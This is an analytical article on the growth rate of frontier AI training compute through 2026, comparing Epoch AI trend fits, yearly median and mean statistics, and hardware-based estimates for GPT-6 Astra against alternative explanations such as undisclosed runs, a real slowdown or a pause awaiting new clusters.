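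Finally, the leading developers have been taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew faster than the world's total in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that by the end of the year the company used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI chips, weighted by speed. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x per year, compared with 3x for OpenAI.

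Leading AI companies' computing power cannot grow faster than the world's total for long. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow by 4x per year while the total grows by 3x. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the industry as a whole. Epoch calculates that for the whole industry to grow by 4x per year, it would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

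## 2026: the growth rate recalculated with the latest estimates

When Epoch AI updated its dashboard on 5 November 2026, it still put growth in training compute for frontier language models (the top five by training compute) at 5x per year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's research overview gives the same rate, with a 90% CI of 4x to 6x.

Epoch fitted a single straight line to the whole period, so the rate cannot show whether growth changed after ChatGPT. Suppose training compute grew by 6.25x per year in the first half of the period and by 4x per year in the second, with models spread evenly over time. A line fitted on a logarithmic scale would average the two halves and give exactly 5x per year, and it would give the same result if the slower half had come first. The confidence interval does not help, because it measures the uncertainty in the rate on the assumption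 that the rate was constant.

Starting the trend line in early 2020 also raises the average growth rate, because the largest language models at that time still used much less training compute than the AlphaGo systems of 2017 and were catching up.

Models from 2026 probably have little effect on the growth rate. According to Epoch AI, training compute on the top-five trend has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5x per year, that growth takes 5.7 years, so a trend line starting in January 2020 would end in autumn 2025. A line extended to November 2026 would rise about 60,000-fold.

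Epoch AI's overview lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and does not mention GPT-6 Astra. The overview is probably out of date, because it lists a data centre with 700,000 H100 equivalents as the world's largest, while the dashboard lists one with 1.5 million. The omission therefore does not mean that Epoch thinks Astra was smaller than Grok 4.

Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the highest of Epoch's estimates up to each month, through August 2026, and concludes that growth is still exponential rather than linear. Growth is exponential at both 3x and 5x per year, so that conclusion doesn't settle whether the rate changed after 2022. A running maximum also stays flat when a developer trains a larger model in secret, which makes missing data look like a stall in growth.

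Epoch's fit for notable models from February 2022 to May 2024 seems to be the only published regression that starts near ChatGPT's launch. Its central estimate is 4.4x per year, with a very wide interval.

### Medians that jump 48-fold

Yearly statistics avoid the problem of a trend line that crosses the dividing date, but they can mislead in other ways. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a study of how nations compete over AI, summarises the training compute of Epoch's notable models for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The table gives its figures in FLOP and the yearly growth of each statistic.

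| Statistic | 2023 (65 models) | 2024 (48 models) | 2025 (37 models) | Growth to 2024 | Growth to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 4.9 × 10¹⁶ | 5.9 × 10²⁰ | 9.6 × 10²¹ | 12,000x | 16x |
| Median | 6.3 × 10²² | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 48x | 1.35x |
| Mean | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.0x | 6.5x |
| Largest | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.76x | 13x |

The growth trend in training compute depends on the statistic used, even for the same models. Median compute grew very quickly in 2024 and then almost stopped growing, while growth in mean compute sped up in 2025. The compute used in the largest run fell before rising 13-fold.

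Clancy and Naugle attributed the 48-fold jump to the arrival and rapid development of large language models. They set it aside as exceptional and used 1.35x per year as one growth rate for future models. They warned that their findings were extremely preliminary.

A change in which models the database includes could explain much of the jump. The smallest model of 2023 used only about a tenth as much compute as AlexNet did in 2012, while the smallest of 2024 used more than a thousand times as much as AlexNet. Developers were still training small models in 2024, but those models had less time to qualify for the database. Small academic models often qualify as notable by reaching 1,000 citations. When Clancy and Naugle downloaded the data in February 2026, papers from 2023 had been collecting citations for two or three years, and papers from late 2025 for only a few months.

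Large models can qualify as notable without delay, because Epoch AI also counts any model that has over a million monthly users or cost over a million dollars to develop. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, a million dollars buys about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, so any recent model trained with more compute than that qualifies on cost alone.

Leaving small models out of the sample can raise the median even if no developer uses more compute. The 2024 sample has 17 fewer models than the 2023 sample. If the 17 smallest models of 2023 had been missing and the rest unchanged, the median would have moved from the 33rd-smallest model to between the 41st and 42nd. Notable models typically lie about 1.8 OOM from their trend line. If the logarithms of their compute follow a bell curve with that spread, the shift raises the median about fourfold. This is far short of 48-fold, but the sample may have changed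 by more than the loss of 17 models.

Mean training compute in 2025 depends mostly on two xAI models. Grok 4 alone accounts for a third of all the compute in that year's sample, and Grok 3 accounts for almost another third if it is included at Epoch's estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Without them, the mean would have grown by about 2.5x instead of 6.5x.

Clancy and Naugle compared their 1.35x with a range of 2.4x to 3.0x per year, which they took from the rising cost of training hardware. That range underestimates growth in compute, because a dollar buys more computation every year.

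### GPT-6 Astra and the models without estimates

The only public figure for the training compute of a leading 2026 model is second-hand. *AI*, a newsletter post from 22 October (Parekh, 2026), reports *New York Times* estimates of the operations needed to train each generation of GPT, from 18 quintillion for GPT-1 in 2018 to "nearly an octillion" for GPT-6 Astra (an octillion is 10²⁷). Parekh calls this a 50-million-fold increase, which would put Astra at about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

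Parekh says the *Times*'s numbers are based on Epoch's estimates. He does not describe the method or say whether Epoch estimated Astra's compute itself or the *Times* calculated it from other Epoch data. Neither Epoch's dashboard nor its overview gives a figure for Astra.

The number is at least plausible. Astra's 100,000 Blackwell GPUs each have a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. With 105 days, the midpoint of Infobae's range of 90 to 120, and 40% utilization, the hardware method gives:

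100,000 × 105 days × 86,400 seconds × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 9.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is very close to the reported figure, but the agreement may only mean that someone else did the same calculation from the same public statements. Varying utilization from 30 to 50% and using the full range of durations gives 5.8 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the chips could have performed twice as many operations, which raises the upper end to 2.6 × 10²⁷.

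The evidence for the number of chips is better than the evidence for the duration. Infobae reports that the run took place at the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas. Clancy and Naugle reproduce an Epoch estimate from around the start of 2026 that Abilene had computing power equal to about 255,000 H100s. A hundred thousand Blackwells equal about 250,000 H100s, so OpenAI seems to have used almost the entire site at the time. A much larger cluster would have needed a second site or buildings that opened later.

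It is also unclear which stages of training the estimate covers. PC Gamer reports that Brockman said "so much" of Astra's compute went into safety and alignment. Some of that compute may have gone to post-training and some to experiments outside the final run. An estimate based on the number of chips and days would include everything that ran on the cluster in that time, while one based on parameters and training data would probably cover only pre-training.

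There is even less evidence about the training compute of the other leading models of 2026. Anthropic revealed Mythos in April, and Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* places it in a class of new, larger models with "Spud", a base model OpenAI was then preparing. Brockman called Spud "a new pre-train", meaning that OpenAI had trained it from scratch instead of adding more post-training to an older model. The article gives no compute figure for either model. There also appears to be no public compute estimate for Google's Gemini 4 or any xAI model after Grok 4.

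### Growth from one record to the next

The table gives growth rates between the largest known training runs, based on 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 10²⁷ for Astra. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* also uses the GPT-4 figure.

| From | To | Increase | Years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 67x | 2.8 | 4.5x |
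| GPT-4 | Grok 3, February 2025 (4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | 22x | 1.9 | 4.9x |
| GPT-4 | Grok 3 (3 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | 14x | 1.9 | 4.0x |
| GPT-4 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 24x | 2.3 | 3.9x |
| GPT-4 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 48x | 3.5 | 3.0x |
| Grok 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 2x | 1.2 | 1.8x |

From GPT-4 to Grok 3, the record for training compute grew about as fast as it had before GPT-4. By the time of Astra, the average growth rate since GPT-4 had fallen to 3.0x per year. If growth had continued at 4x per year after GPT-4, the largest run would have reached 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026, and at 5x it would have reached 5.6 × 10²⁷.

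If the estimate of Astra's training compute is off by a factor of two, the average growth rate since GPT-4 could be anywhere from 2.5x to 3.7x per year. The rate since Grok 4, estimated at 1.8x per year, is much less certain because the interval is so short. The same error could put it anywhere from 1.0x (no growth) to 3.3x.

The error could also be larger than twofold. Epoch's "Likely" grade allows a tenfold margin, which would put average growth since GPT-4 anywhere from 1.6x to 5.9x per year. Astra's chips could have performed 5.8 × 10²⁶ to 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 to 120 days, which narrows the range to 2.6x to 4.0x. OpenAI would have had to train Astra for almost 11 months to reach the 5x line with 100,000 chips at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization.

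The newspaper's comparison with GPT-1, a 50-million-fold increase over eight years, works out to about 9x per year. That is well above the rates in the table, but nearly all the excess comes from the years before GPT-4. Compute for OpenAI's flagship models grew by about 19x per year from GPT-1 to GPT-4, while the company caught up with the frontier, and by 3.0x per year from GPT-4 to Astra.

The growth rate between record models also changes abruptly with the date of the calculation. In January 2025, the largest known model was still Gemini Ultra, which had used 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4, so growth since GPT-4 would have been 1.6x per year. A month later xAI released Grok 3, and the rate rose to 4x or 5x per year. Almost 14 months separate Grok 4 from Astra, about as long as Gemini Ultra held the record. That gap is not unusual, but this time the new record is only about twice the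 old one in compute.

The known record fits three explanations: developers may have trained larger models without disclosing their size, growth may really have slowed since early 2025, or companies may have been waiting for new clusters.

### Larger runs that nobody has disclosed

Anthropic or Google may have done larger training runs that are missing from the record, because public data is limited. The record up to 2025 depends heavily on xAI, which said more about its hardware than its rivals did, and the figure for Astra depends on public statements about OpenAI's chips.

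Epoch AI's methods would probably not reveal such a run either. To find models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch looked for benchmark scores at least as high as those of the weakest models known to exceed that level. This method can identify a model that probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP, but it cannot distinguish a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP from one trained with 3 × 10²⁷.

OpenAI is unlikely to have released a larger model before Astra, because Brockman called Astra's run the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. Any missing model would therefore have to be another developer's, and the size of the known data centres limits how large it could have been. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days.

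| Growth per year since GPT-4 | Largest run by September 2026 | H100 equivalents needed for 100 days, 16-bit | Same, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 280,000 | 140,000 |
| 4x | 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 760,000 | 380,000 |
| 5x | 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,640,000 | 820,000 |

The three largest sites in the Epoch data that Clancy and Naugle reproduce were Meta's Prometheus (476,000 H100 equivalents), the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle (472,000) and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Georgia (437,000). Any of them could have handled a training run on the 4x line at 8-bit precision. Anthropic could therefore have trained Mythos or a later model at that scale if it was willing to use most of New Carlisle for three months.

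A 100-day training run at any one of these sites could not have used enough compute to keep growth at 5x per year. A developer would have needed to train for about six months at 8-bit precision or to connect several sites, which would be hard to hide from analysts who track data centres by satellite.

Hidden runs could thus explain the difference between 3x and 4x, but the evidence shows only that they were possible. Big Technology describes Mythos as larger than earlier models without specifying how much larger, and a model can have more parameters without setting a record for compute.

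### A real slowdown since early 2025

The simplest explanation is that the estimates are roughly right and growth slowed. From Grok 3 to Astra, training compute grew 1.7x per year if Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 2.2x per year if it used 3 × 10²⁶, and both rates are less than half of 5x.

Developers had a reason to slow down, since reasoning training gave them large improvements for little additional compute. Transformer calculated that a GPT-5 on the earlier trend would have used 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training. OpenAI seems to have reached that amount only with GPT-6, 13 months after GPT-5, and even then the figure for Astra may include post-training.

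The slower growth in chip sales since 2024 also suggests slower growth in training compute, because companies cannot keep devoting a larger share of their chips to a single run.

The main objection is that the calculation starts from Grok 3, which xAI made unusually large for its time. Growth measured from an outlier always looks slow, and studies that started from AlphaGo Zero had the same problem. The calculation could instead start from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in the same month as Grok 3, but there are two estimates of its training compute, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which is closer. The estimate from its benchmark scores, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, gives growth of 6.1x per year up to Astra. Epoch's remarks on its cost imply 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives only 1.8x per year.

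A comparison over a longer period avoids both models. OpenAI trained GPT-3, GPT-4 and Astra, and each was the largest known language model when it came out. Training compute grew by 4.5x per year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by 3.0x per year from GPT-4 to Astra. For the rate to stay at 4.5x, Astra would have needed 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost four times the reported figure.

Errors in the estimates could shrink this difference but probably not remove it. The lowest plausible estimate for GPT-4, 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would reduce growth before GPT-4 to 4.3x. Combined with the highest hardware estimate for Astra, it would raise growth afterwards to 4.1x. Growth in OpenAI's largest runs therefore slowed under every combination of these assumptions, though perhaps only slightly. This is stronger evidence of a slowdown than the rate since Grok 3, but it covers only one company and depends on a duration that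 Infobae reported without a source. It also doesn't show whether the slowdown began in early 2025, because there is no data point between GPT-4 and Astra.

### A pause before companies use new clusters

Growth may also have slowed only temporarily, because the largest clusters were not ready. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. A company that started one in early 2024, after the surge in chip sales, would have finished it around spring 2026 and could have released a model trained there some months later.

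Astra fits this explanation fairly well. OpenAI apparently filled the Abilene site as it stood at the start of 2026, so it could not have used many more chips there. Other companies were opening larger sites. Epoch AI lists the largest site as having 200,000 H100 equivalents in February 2025, the month xAI released Grok 3, and 300,000 that June. By November 2026, Colossus 2 had 1.5 million. The largest site grew more than sevenfold while the largest known run grew two- or threefold.

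All of Colossus 2 could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, or 10²⁸ at 8-bit. A model trained with that much compute and released in March 2027 would bring average growth since GPT-4 back to 3.9x per year at 16-bit, or 4.7x at 8-bit. But xAI, which Epoch AI now calls SpaceXAI, would have to use the whole site for one training run.

Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta could already repeat GPT-4's training about 70 times in the 90 to 100 days the original took. That is about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 1.5 times the estimate for Astra, which came out nine months later. The hardware for a larger run than Astra's therefore existed, but either nobody used it for one or nobody disclosed doing so.

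Even if a developer had used the whole site for 100 days and released the model in June 2026, growth since GPT-4 would have averaged 3.7x per year, slower than the earlier trend. Lee notes that larger data centres also let companies run more and bigger experiments, so a company might reasonably have preferred many smaller runs to a single record-setting one.

OpenAI's next large run will help show whether growth has paused or slowed lastingly. Huang expects it to use 400,000 GPUs, four times as many as Astra. According to Infobae, that many GPUs could fill the entire Abilene complex and use about 1.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that AI data centres in the United States will use 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. The run would need only 4 to 6% of that, so the national power supply need not prevent it.

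Huang gave no start date or duration for the run. If OpenAI used the same kind of chip for as long as it did for Astra, the run would use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the model came out by September 2027, training compute would have grown at least 4x per year since Astra. With a release that month, average growth since GPT-4 would be only about 3.2x per year. OpenAI would have to release the model by the end of 2026 to bring that average back to 4x.
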